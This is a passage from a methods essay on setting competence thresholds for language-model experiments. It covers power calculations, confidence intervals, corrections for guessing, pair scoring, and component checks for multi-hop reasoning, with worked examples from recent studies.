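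In the abstract version, the problems are coloured balls and the model answers KEEP or PASS. In the full version, they are numerical problems and the model has to write a working script as its tool. Wang and Xu measured the percentage of a model's commitments that it made at a type's first appearance, where lower is better.

Wang and Xu applied the check to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol. To pass, each model had to complete all 24 sessions of the abstract version, average at least 2.5 commitments per session, and make no more than half of them at first sight. Both models used all three commitments in every session, and made 15% and 24% of them at first sight. In the full version, these figures rose to 88% and 100%. Wang and Xu conclude that the models can budget but that the coding task suppresses this ability. Without the abstract version, they could not have distinguished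 suppression from a lack of ability.

Because the abstract version is also the baseline for the main comparison, a model that passed it by luck would tend to do worse in the full version even if the format made no difference. With 24 sessions and rises of more than 70 points, luck is not a plausible explanation.

Wang and Xu did not apply the check to the two Claude models in the same comparison, though both would have met the same three criteria. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, which they used for a training experiment, would have failed, because it made 74% of its commitments at first sight in the abstract version, well above the 50% limit. It kept a type about as often at its first appearance (58%) as at its second (57%), so repetition seems not to have affected its choices. The limit would have excluded at least one such model, which gives it some support.

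The registered plan had a fourth criterion, which Wang and Xu mention only in a footnote. It required a model to collect, in the abstract version, at least 90% as many points as a statistical player with the same information. They left it out of the main description because both models passed it, with 96% and 100%, and dropping it changed neither result.

However, the fourth criterion covers a weakness in the other three. A player that ignored the colours and kept a ball at random one time in ten would pass those three. By a rough calculation from the design, it would make about 2.8 commitments per session, fewer than 30% of them at first sight. But it would collect only about three quarters as many points as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the fourth criterion would exclude it.

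Requiring a minimum number of commitments is also useful, because a percentage based on few cases means little. In the full version, which had no such minimum, GPT-5.4-mini wrote no script in 13 of 24 sessions, and its figure of 88% comes from only 25 scripts.

Wang and Xu call the check preregistered and say they froze the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, but they do not name a registry.

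### Requiring both answers in a pair

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether tasks from the same domain depend on the same neurons. They compared four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each of their 46 tasks consists of pairs of questions with a small difference that changes the correct answer, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". They applied a threshold to each task within each model, requiring the model to answer both questions correctly in at least 60% of the task's pairs, and analysed only the pairs that it got right.

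Qwen2.5-72B passed on all 46 tasks and OLMo-2-32B on 35, with the other four models in between. All six models passed on 29 tasks. On the hardest task, multiplying and dividing three numbers written out in words, only Qwen2.5-72B passed, scoring 69%. For each pair of tasks, Han and colleagues averaged the overlap in neurons over the models that had passed on both. This uses all the available data, but every average involving the hardest task comes from Qwen2.5-72B alone. Han and colleagues had also adjusted some prompts to raise accuracy. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks include two worked examples because the models did too poorly without them.

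The chance level of 25% assumes that a guessing model answers the two questions independently, with a 50% chance of getting each right. Without independence, this level can be too low. A decoder with no information about the right answers gets both members of a pair right half the time if it always gives them opposite answers. When Sion simulated such a decoder, a test against 25% wrongly detected a real effect in every dataset, and Sion replaced the test before collecting the data. The 60% threshold is above 50%, so it is likely to exclude this kind of guessing too.

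A model can pass without being able to solve most of the task. If it guesses independently on the pairs it cannot solve, it needs to solve only about 47% of all pairs to get 60% right. About a fifth of the pairs that Han and colleagues kept would then be lucky guesses, which could exaggerate the effect of an intervention.

Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the study's main result, a comparison between two kinds of intervention, because they should increase the measured drop in accuracy for both. Altering the neurons most important for one task reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

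Han and colleagues also used GPT-2, which is much older and smaller than the six main models and did not beat chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. If the vocabulary of the tasks alone had produced the separation in the larger models, GPT-2 should have shown it too. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 differs from the other models in more than its accuracy on these tasks.

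The methods section states the 60% rule but mentions no registration or date for it, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers chose the number before or after seeing the scores.

### How the thresholds compare

None of the four papers justifies its competence threshold where it sets it. Sion explains why a check is necessary, but not why the threshold should be 70%. Wang and Xu do justify a different number. Their plan attributes the change in behaviour to the first step between versions at which first-sight commitments rise by 30 points or more. They chose 30 because it was about half the gap in their pilot and about four standard errors with 24 sessions. They could have explained the limits in the competence check the same way. A researcher who has to write down a reason must at least consider how often a guessing model would pass.

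The percentages are not directly comparable because the chance levels differ. Sion's 70% threshold is less strict than the 60% that Han and colleagues required. A model that guesses when it has no solution can reach 70% on two-option items by solving 40% of them, but it must solve 47% of the pairs to reach 60%. Shan's rule is much stricter than either. The table gives the share a model must solve in each study where it can be calculated.

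| Study | Minimum | Items used for the check | Score from guessing | Share solved at the minimum | What happened | Status of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sion | 70% correct choices | 16 graphs of depth 2 at first; larger sets for later models | 50% | 40% | One of four models passed; the main hypothesis failed | Described as preregistered |
| Shan | 14 of 16 exact answers in each of four slices | All 16 symbols per slice, on two sets of data | 6% | 87% | 12 of 36 candidates eligible, then six; one passed the main test both times | Prespecified in a private record |
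| Wang and Xu | All sessions complete, at least 2.5 commitments per session, at most 50% at first sight | 24 sessions of the abstract version | No single figure | Not applicable | Both models passed, then did badly in the full version | Described as preregistered; no registry named |
| Han and colleagues | 60% of pairs with both answers correct | Between 204 and 2,664 pairs per task | 25% | 47% | Models passed on 35 to 46 of 46 tasks | No registration mentioned with the rule |

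## Choosing the cut-off and the number of test items

A researcher can calculate a competence threshold instead of picking a round number. She first works out how high the base accuracy must be for the main experiment to detect the effect she cares about. Then she chooses enough test items to distinguish models that reach this level from models that don't.

### From the smallest effect to the threshold

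The calculation starts with the smallest effect worth detecting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using the smallest change that would alter someone's decision, rather than the change the researcher hopes to find. In the experiment on deleted reasoning, the researcher might decide that the reasoning matters if the model loses half its ability without it.

She also has to choose the error rates of her test. By convention, researchers use a two-sided test at the 5% level, which reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. They aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. If the intervention changes accuracy from *a* to *b*, and each condition has its own items, the number of items per condition is about

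*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

The part in square brackets measures the random variation in the two scores. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula is a simple case of one that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives for comparing two models.

When accuracy halves from a starting value *a*, the formula reduces to *n* = 7.85 × (6/*a* − 5). A fall from 60% to 30% takes about 40 items per condition, but a fall from 4% to 2% takes about 1,140. At a given starting accuracy, smaller differences need more items. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that distinguishing 50% from 57% takes 796 observations per condition, according to a standard power program. The general formula above gives 794.

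Guessing increases the number of items needed, because correct guesses make up for part of any loss in ability. On a two-option task, a model with 80% accuracy solves 60% of the items and guesses the rest. If it loses half its ability, its accuracy falls only to 65%, and detecting that drop takes about 136 items per condition.

If the number of items is fixed, the researcher can use the formula in reverse to find the lowest base accuracy at which she could detect the loss of half the model's ability. The table gives this minimum, rounded up, for 80% power.

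| Items per condition | Open answers (chance near 0%) | Four options | Two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53% | 77% | 92% |
| 100 | 34% | 64% | 84% |
| 200 | 20% | 53% | 76% |
| 400 | 11% | 45% | 69% |

With 200 two-option items in each condition, she should therefore require 76%. A 70% threshold suits an experiment with about 350 items per condition, or about 90 if she only wants to detect the complete loss of the ability. The threshold still depends on a judgement about which effects matter, but the reader can see that judgement.

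These figures are conservative if both conditions use the same items, because an item that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the other, and the comparison cancels much of that shared variation. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), items accounted for 74.5% of the variation in scores, and using the same 80 items for both models reduced the smallest detectable difference by 41%. An experiment with separate items would need almost three times as many to detect the same difference. The gain depends on the data, so a researcher who plans to rely on it should estimate it from a pilot.

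### The check as a test with two errors

The thresholds in the table refer to true accuracy, the share of items a model would get right given an unlimited supply of similar ones. A competence check uses only a sample, so a model below the threshold can pass and one above it can fail.

Sion's first check required 70% accuracy on 16 two-option graphs. Eleven correct answers is only 68.75%, so a model actually needed 12, or 75%. The next table shows how often models of different true accuracy would pass this check and a 60-item version.

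| True accuracy | Share solved | Passes with 12 of 16 | Passes with 42 of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0% | 3.8% | 0.13% |
| 60% | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| 70% | 40% | 45% | 56% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 98% |

The 16-item check rejects most models that guess, but it also rejects one in five models with a true accuracy of 80%. With 60 items, both errors become rare. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 70% will pass about half the time however many items there are. So if the main experiment only works with a true accuracy of at least 70%, a cut-off score of 70% will admit many models that fall slightly short.

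Under a stricter rule, a model passes only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above the threshold. *KinyaMed* (2026), which sets requirements for an evaluation dataset, uses this rule and calculates how many items it requires. To show with 80% power that accuracy exceeds 82%, the evaluation needs 710 items if the true accuracy is 86%. For another measure with a threshold of 91%, it needs 1,535 items if the true value is 93%, 365 if it is 95% and 145 if it is 97%.

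The number of items needed depends most on the distance between the model's true accuracy and the threshold. By the same kind of calculation, showing that accuracy exceeds 70% takes about 160 items if the true accuracy is 80%, but fewer than 40 if it is 90%. The strict rule seems worth the extra items when the researcher intends to publish a null result as evidence, because a model that can't do the task could produce the same result. For a first screening of many models, the simpler rule is probably enough.

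### Confidence intervals for small samples

Sion's first model got 9 of 16 graphs right. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for this score runs from about 33% to 77%. It includes both chance and the 70% threshold, so the check did not establish whether the model could do the task. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would get 9 or fewer right about 18% of the time. With 34 of 60 items correct, a similar score, the interval would run from about 44% to 68%, which excludes 70%.

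Passing scores are uncertain too. At depth 4, which mattered for the main hypothesis, Gemma made 48 correct choices out of 60. The interval for that score runs from 68% to 88%, so Gemma would not have passed a 70% threshold under the strict rule.

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed. Miller recommends this method for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should not use it with fewer than a few hundred questions. When a model answers every question correctly, the textbook interval has zero width. For Gemma's 60 out of 60 at depth 2, it would run from 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 94% to 100%.

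Bowyer and colleagues also simulated evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 items, textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also performed poorly in small samples. Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals did well.

The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. It answers the researcher's question more directly than the other methods. After 9 correct answers out of 16, the probability that the model's true accuracy is above 70% is about 10%, and the probability that it is above 50% is about 69%. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies in their main simulations from the same flat distribution, which favours the Bayesian method. With other distributions, it generally still did at least as well as the textbook method.

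For a check with a few dozen items, there is little reason to use the textbook interval, since the better methods are just as easy to run. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes intervals and significance tests from a table of per-item results. The sample-size formula above also relies on the normal approximation, so the small sample sizes it gives are rough. A slightly different version gives 42 items instead of 40 for the fall from 60% to 30%.

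### Correcting for guessing

Rearranging the earlier formula for base accuracy gives the correction for guessing, which turns an accuracy *a* and a chance level *c* into the share of items solved, *k*:

*k* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

After correcting for guessing, an accuracy of 80% means that the model solved 60% of the items if each has two options, and 73% if each has four. The correction also widens the uncertainty interval. With two options the width doubles, so Gemma's 48 out of 60 corresponds to anything from 36% to 76% solved.

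"Significantly better than chance" is a poor competence threshold because a model can meet it while solving few of the items. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026) tests whether models can tell how two sentences relate, with three possible answers. On its 114 items, the lowest score that beats chance in a one-sided 5% test is 47, or 41.2%. Corrected for guessing, that score means the model has solved about 12% of the items. The requirement gets weaker with more items. On 1,000 two-option items, a model passes with 527 correct answers, which means it has solved about 5%.

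In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used thresholds of this kind for several of the 13 psychological tasks they gave to 54 models. In one task, the model read a series of letters and said whether each letter matched the one two places back. To pass, it had to say "match" significantly more often when there was a match than when there wasn't. Of the 32 models that passed, 19 had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on matches and on non-matches) below 60%, and only three reached 80%. Hou and colleagues warn that passing does not mean performing well. They used the thresholds to test whether models with some minimal ability still differed from people. A low threshold may be enough for that, but it would not be enough for an experiment that has to detect a loss of ability.

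The correction assumes that a model either can solve an item or guesses at random among all the options. This is wrong when the model has partial knowledge. On a four-option task, a model that can always rule out two wrong options and guesses between the other two will score 50% on average, and the formula will give the share of items solved as one third. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, can give each item its own difficulty and guessing rate, as *Simulating LLM Evaluation Datasets Using Psychometric Models* (2025) describes, but a small check has too few data to estimate them.

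The chance level may also be wrong. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested a model on the four answer options of legal multiple-choice questions, without the questions. Each item came up eight times, with the options in random order. The model answered 1,419 items correctly all eight times, while guessing would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. On items like these, a model can score far above 25% without understanding the question.

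*CamSpokenNLI* has the same problem. In Camfranglais, one of its two languages, the models averaged about 53 correct answers out of 114 when shown both sentences and about 54 when shown only the second. Both scores beat chance, so beating chance is not evidence that the models compared the sentences. A better baseline is the model's accuracy on prompts that lack the information needed to solve the task. If that accuracy is clearly above chance, the researcher should use it as *c* or replace the items.

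### Scoring in pairs

Pair scoring gives credit only when the model answers both questions in a matched pair correctly. It works best if the two questions have different correct answers. A model that always answers "A" then gets half the individual questions right but none of the pairs.

The disadvantage is that the chance level rises from 25% to 50% if the model always gives opposite answers instead of guessing independently. A researcher who doesn't know how her model guesses should assume 50%. A 60% threshold is then safe only with enough pairs. With 30 pairs, a model that guesses this way would reach 60% about 18% of the time. With 204 pairs, the number in Han and colleagues' smallest task, it would reach 60% about 0.2% of the time.

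Pair scoring also halves the number of observations, from 60 questions to 30 pairs. Gemma's perfect score on 30 pairs gives a Wilson interval from 89% to 100%, wider than the interval for its 60 single graphs.

### Several requirements at once

Each extra requirement makes it less likely that a competent model will pass. Shan required at least 14 exact answers out of 16 in each of four slices. A model with a true accuracy of 87.5% (14 out of 16) passes one slice about 68% of the time. If the slices are independent, it passes all four only 21% of the time (0.68⁴). A model would need a true accuracy of about 94.5% to pass all four 80% of the time.

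In practice, slices are rarely independent. In Shan's confirmation data, accuracy was 84.4% for the two main prompt wordings. If errors had been independent at that accuracy, about three of the 36 candidates would have been eligible. Six were eligible, because the errors were concentrated in some slices and others were nearly perfect. A calculation that assumes independence is still useful for planning, because it helps the researcher notice that a rule which looks moderate may be severe.

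The same arithmetic applies to requirements of different kinds. If a model has a 90% chance of meeting each of five independent criteria, it has a 59% chance of meeting them all. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), a study of extreme scores, the sample size would give a single test 80% power to detect the smallest effect worth publishing. But the registered rule has two parts, and together they detect that effect only about 46% of the time. To reach 80% power, the effect would have to be 1.5 times as large.

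An advantage of requiring every test to succeed is that the researcher need not correct for the number of tests. Shan's main test had 12 components, and she used the largest of their p-values as the candidate's p-value. If even one of the 12 effects is absent, the candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing at the 5% level. She had to correct only for having 36 candidates, any of which could have passed.

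A researcher who requires several criteria should calculate the power of the whole rule, which is the chance that a competent model meets all of them. For 80% power with four independent criteria, the model must have about a 95% chance of meeting each. The researcher should also word a failed result carefully. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) requires three comparisons to succeed. It labels cases where any of them fails "Tests not passed" and explains that this does not show the effect is absent.

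### Setting an upper limit

An experiment that aims to improve performance also needs a maximum base accuracy. The formula is symmetrical, so halving the error rate from 4% to 2% takes the same 1,140 items per condition as halving accuracy from 4% to 2%. Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% takes about 430 items. With 200 items per condition, the researcher can detect a halving of the error rate only if base accuracy is at most about 80%. A fixed limit of 90%, as in Vaccaro's example, would be too high for that experiment.

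High baseline accuracy is less of a problem when the intervention is expected to lower accuracy. Detecting a ten-point fall takes about 100 items per condition from a baseline of 98%, compared with about 350 from 70%. But the task may be so easy that the model can do it without whatever the researcher removes. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting task with and without reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini answered 163 of 500 items correctly without reasoning and 480 with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 500 correctly both times, and the paper calls the effect of reasoning on this model "untestable".

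An upper limit on accuracy with reasoning would not have solved this problem, because it would also have excluded GPT-5.4-mini, which reached 96% and showed a large effect. Registering items at several levels of difficulty seems better for this kind of study, since a model that can solve the easier items without reasoning may still need it for the harder ones.

### Repeated answers and related items

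All these calculations assume independent items. The 500 answers per model in the letter-counting task came from only five items, with 100 answers to each. If a model tends to give the same answer whenever it sees an item, most of those answers add little information about its ability to count letters in general. A standard approximation for the number of independent observations is

*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

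Here *N* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number per item, and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same item. With a correlation of 0.5, the 500 answers give about as much information as 10 independent ones. Running a 16-item check four times is therefore not equivalent to running a 64-item check. *CamSpokenNLI* likewise treats its three runs on the same items as evidence of consistency, not as independent replications.

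Repeating each question can still help, because it reduces the uncertainty that comes from the model's randomness. Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question then reduce the variance of the mean score by a third, and four reduce it by half. Repetition can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

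How much repetition helps depends on the task. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that a set of models averaged about 83% both on answering questions about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. When a question was repeated, the models answered more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Adding new questions would therefore help more on the table task, while repeating questions would help more on the logic task.

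*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the main experiment uses new items, the competence check has to estimate accuracy on the wider population, and its uncertainty interval must include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

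The check should use the same temperature as the main experiment. Setting the temperature to zero avoids the model's randomness by making it always give its most probable answer, but this can also change its accuracy. Miller therefore advises against it unless the researcher wants to study the model at that setting. In his example, the model's probability of answering correctly varies evenly from one third to 100% across the questions of a true-or-false test. Its expected accuracy is 67% with ordinary sampling but 75% at temperature zero, so it would miss a 70% threshold in the first case and meet it in the second. If the answer is a single token, the researcher can remove the sampling noise without changing the temperature by averaging the probabilities that the model gives to the correct answers.

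Different items can also depend on one another. The items in *KinyaMed* come from a small set of seed phrases, and the paper warns that the effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of items. Miller found that on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, as if DROP had roughly a ninth as many questions. The same caution applies to Sion's families of 16 graph variants.

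Miller's adjustment for such clusters works well with many clusters, but in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues it gave intervals that were too narrow on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was accurate at every sample size they tried. For a competence check, it is simpler to use one item from each family, or one pair if the check scores pairs, and to count families when calculating the sample size.

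## Checking the parts of a multi-step task

Even a carefully calculated threshold applies to a single score, and a low score on a multi-step task can have several causes. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 967 questions with four steps each. In one, the model must name a political party in the home country of the author of *Candida*. The party was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of different three-member committees that can be formed from seven candidates. The model must identify the author as Bernard Shaw and his home country as Ireland, calculate that there are 35 possible committees, and identify Fine Gael as the party founded in 1933.

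A component check tests each step or fact on its own, which helps the researcher work out why a model gave a wrong answer. A model that picks the Labour Party may be unable to recall when the Irish parties began, may have miscounted the committees, or may be able to answer each part separately but fail to combine them.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has *k* steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability *p*. If a single error ruins the answer, the model succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ. At 95% per step, it completes four steps 81% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes eight steps only 43% of the time. To reach 70% on a four-step task, it needs about 91.5% per step.

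*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to show how much a small gain in accuracy per step matters in a long task. It measures how many steps a model can take before its chance of success drops to half, which the formula puts at about seven steps with 90% accuracy per step and 69 steps with 99%. Errors in the estimate of step accuracy also grow with the number of steps. If a researcher knows only that step accuracy lies between 92% and 98%, the predicted success rate for four steps ranges from 72% to 92%, so she still has to measure the whole task.

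Real steps are rarely independent. In the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses, models made an error in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and in 8.9% of steps that followed an error. Because errors cluster, more attempts are free of them than the average accuracy would suggest, as with Shan's slices. The calculation remains exact if each *p* is the chance of getting a step right given that all the earlier ones were right, as in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025).

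A model can also recover from a mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a test that inserts a mistake into one step of a model's written reasoning and makes the model continue from there. The model sometimes carries the mistake through to its answer and sometimes corrects or ignores it.

Accuracy per step may also fall as the task gets longer. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) put chains of facts in the prompt and asked models for the end of the chain, with no written reasoning. Kimi, an open-weight model, answered 99% of questions correctly when they linked three facts, 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six. A researcher who tested only three-fact chains and assumed constant accuracy per fact would have predicted about 98% with six.

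### Testing facts separately and together

Much of the research on component checks uses two-hop questions, which link two facts, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" The researcher asks the model who performed *Imagine* and, separately, who John Lennon's spouse is. She keeps the two-hop question only if the model answers both correctly. She then asks the two-hop question twice, once with chain of thought and once requiring an immediate answer.

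Facts need this check item by item, because a model that can recall who performed one song may not recall who performed another. For a general skill such as addition, a sample of problems is enough. Selecting items this way does not predetermine the result, because the selection depends on the single facts and not on the combined answer. But it gives each model a different set of questions, and a model that can recall more obscure facts may be left with harder ones. Comparisons between models are therefore safer on the questions retained for all of them.

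| Single facts | Two-hop question with chain of thought | Two-hop question without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong | Right or wrong | Right or wrong | The model lacks a fact, so the item says little about combining |
| Both right | Right | Right | The model can combine the facts, unless it used a shortcut |
| Both right | Right | Wrong | The model needs to write out the steps |
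| Both right | Wrong | Wrong | The model cannot combine the facts, or it misread the question |
| Both right | Wrong | Right | Luck, a shortcut or a slip in the written reasoning |

In 2022, after testing models from the GPT-3 family, Ofir Press and colleagues used the term "compositionality gap" for a model's failure to combine facts it can recall. The gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong out of those for which it can recall both facts. If a model can recall both facts for 120 of 200 questions and answers 54 of those 120 correctly, its gap is 66 out of 120, or 55%. Its accuracy over all 200 questions could be as low as 27%, because that figure also counts errors caused by missing facts.

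*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on newer models, using four tasks with 100 examples each. The gap shrank from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but did not improve between the models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. On a larger set of tasks, the gap for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters ranged from 20% to 100%. This model was not better at combining the parts of a task when it did well on the parts themselves, so a good score on the parts cannot replace a test of the whole task.

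Chain of thought can also help with a single step. GPT-5.4 got the last step of the questions in *Omanic* right 66% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 80% of the time when it could reason first. Comparing accuracy on the full question with and without chain of thought therefore measures more than the ability to combine steps. To separate that ability from the improvement on single steps, the researcher should also test the single steps under both conditions.

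### Right answers that skip a step

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining the two facts it depends on. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson's name and "United States" often appear in the same documents, so a model may just associate them. It may also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

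By their analysis, 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts. To build a dataset less open to them, they searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting name and answer never appeared in the same document. They also removed questions that a model might answer correctly without using the starting name. This filtering is only an approximation, because outside researchers can't search the actual training data of most models.

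On the remaining questions, the best models combined known facts about 80% of the time when the linking fact was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year. The linking fact is a year in more than 96% of the dataset's 7,232 questions, so an average over all of them would be close to 6% and would hide the success with countries. A competence check should report results separately for each kind of item in the study.

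Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer in the internal state of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They could find the English opposite when the model correctly translated a word's opposite into Spanish, but they usually found no trace of the director when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director. Their method may have missed the trace, but researchers studying step-by-step reasoning should not assume that a right answer means the model took the steps.

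Removing necessary information from a question helps to detect shortcuts, as well as to find the true chance level. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, removed either the starting name or the first relationship from questions about real facts and excluded the questions that a model still answered correctly. This takes little effort and needs no access to training data, but it can miss memorised answers, because a model that has seen the full question and its answer together may need all the words to recall the answer.

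### What goes wrong with invented facts

To rule out memorised answers, Balesni and colleagues also trained models on 693 pairs of facts about fictional people. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, to train the models to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test.

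All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions with chain of thought, but scored at chance without it. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, works through its layers in order, so it can use the first fact to look up the second only if the second is stored in a later layer. Forcing Llama 3 8B to store the facts in the right order did not help. Storage order could not fully explain the failure anyway, since about half the pairs should have been in the right order by luck.

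A component check would class this result as a failure to combine, but two further experiments show how much it depended on the training. When both facts about a person appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B answered above chance. This can be a false success, because a model trained on a document containing both Russ and Showing can learn to connect them directly, without going through Hay. Many real facts also appear together in documents, so a model may seem to combine facts that a document had already combined.

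In the other experiment, each question combined an invented fact supplied in training, such as that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, with a real fact the model had to know already, such as who created Scala. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. By a rough calculation, it combined the facts in about 30% of the cases where it knew both. When both facts were invented, the same model had appeared unable to combine them at all.

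Experiments with models trained from scratch suggest why. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on single facts and on two-hop questions about some of those facts. The models could combine new pairs of facts if the second fact had been the second step of some question in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, they stayed near chance. Zhang and colleagues found that the upper layers had learned to output a finished answer but had not learned to look up facts. Training those layers further, without any two-hop questions, substantially improved the results.

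*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in natural language. The models recalled 97% of the single facts but could not combine facts about people who had never appeared in a combined context during training. In one experiment in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), accuracy on two-hop questions rose and then declined as training continued, although the model still recalled both facts. The result of a competence check on one saved version of a model may therefore not hold for a later one.

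Invented facts are still the best protection against memorised answers, but the researcher has to choose how to give them to the model. If the model learns them through extra training, a failure is weak evidence of what it can do with ordinary knowledge. Putting them in the prompt avoids that problem, but the experiment then tests reasoning about facts in the prompt rather than stored knowledge. To test stored knowledge, pairing one invented fact with one real fact seems the best compromise.

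### Longer chains and newer models

Ryan Greenblatt later tested models on a new dataset of questions about real facts, without chain of thought. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4 and 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. On four-hop questions, accuracy was at or near chance. If accuracy per hop were constant, Gemini's 60% on two hops would imply about 46% on three, and Opus 4's 31% would imply about 17%. Both models did worse than that, so a researcher should not extrapolate from two steps to three.

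Detkov and colleagues tested 15 open models with their reasoning switched off, and used a question about real facts only if the model knew every fact in it. In their detailed results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, the models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains, the same models correctly answered all the two-hop questions and at least 94% of the three-hop ones.

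Even when the information is in the prompt, success depends on the form of the task. Given a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections, these models named a direct neighbour of a point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time. Finding a point at an exact distance is harder than following a chain, because the model must also rule out closer points. Smaller models struggle with much shorter problems. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the best models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50% on a two-hop question about birth years that took seven short sentences. Guessing gives 33.3%, so they solved only about a quarter of the items without guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing.

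*Omanic* reports results for newer closed models on questions with four answer options. GPT-5.4 scored 49% on the full questions without chain of thought and 71% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 55% and 73%. Multiplying GPT-5.4's accuracies on the four separate steps without chain of thought gives 42%, fairly close to its 49% on the full questions, but this alone does not show that errors in the steps explain the failures.

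Missed steps explain only some of the wrong answers. Even when models answered all four steps correctly, they got only about 60% of the full questions right without chain of thought. They must have made up for this by getting many other questions right despite missing a step, through lucky guesses or shortcuts. Chain of thought raised accuracy by 21.9 points when the models knew all four steps, but made almost no difference when they got three steps wrong. Writing out the reasoning helps a model combine what it knows, but does little to supply missing facts.

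These results make it essential to check that the model can do the whole task if an experiment depends on three or more steps without chain of thought. A model trained specifically for such questions might do better, but longer chains take much more training data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on chains of two, three and four hops and found that the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops.

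### A registered rule for three steps

Suppose an experimenter wants to find out which steps of a three-step calculation the final answer depends on by deleting one written step at a time. The model has to perform every step reliably, because deleting a step it usually gets wrong would show little.

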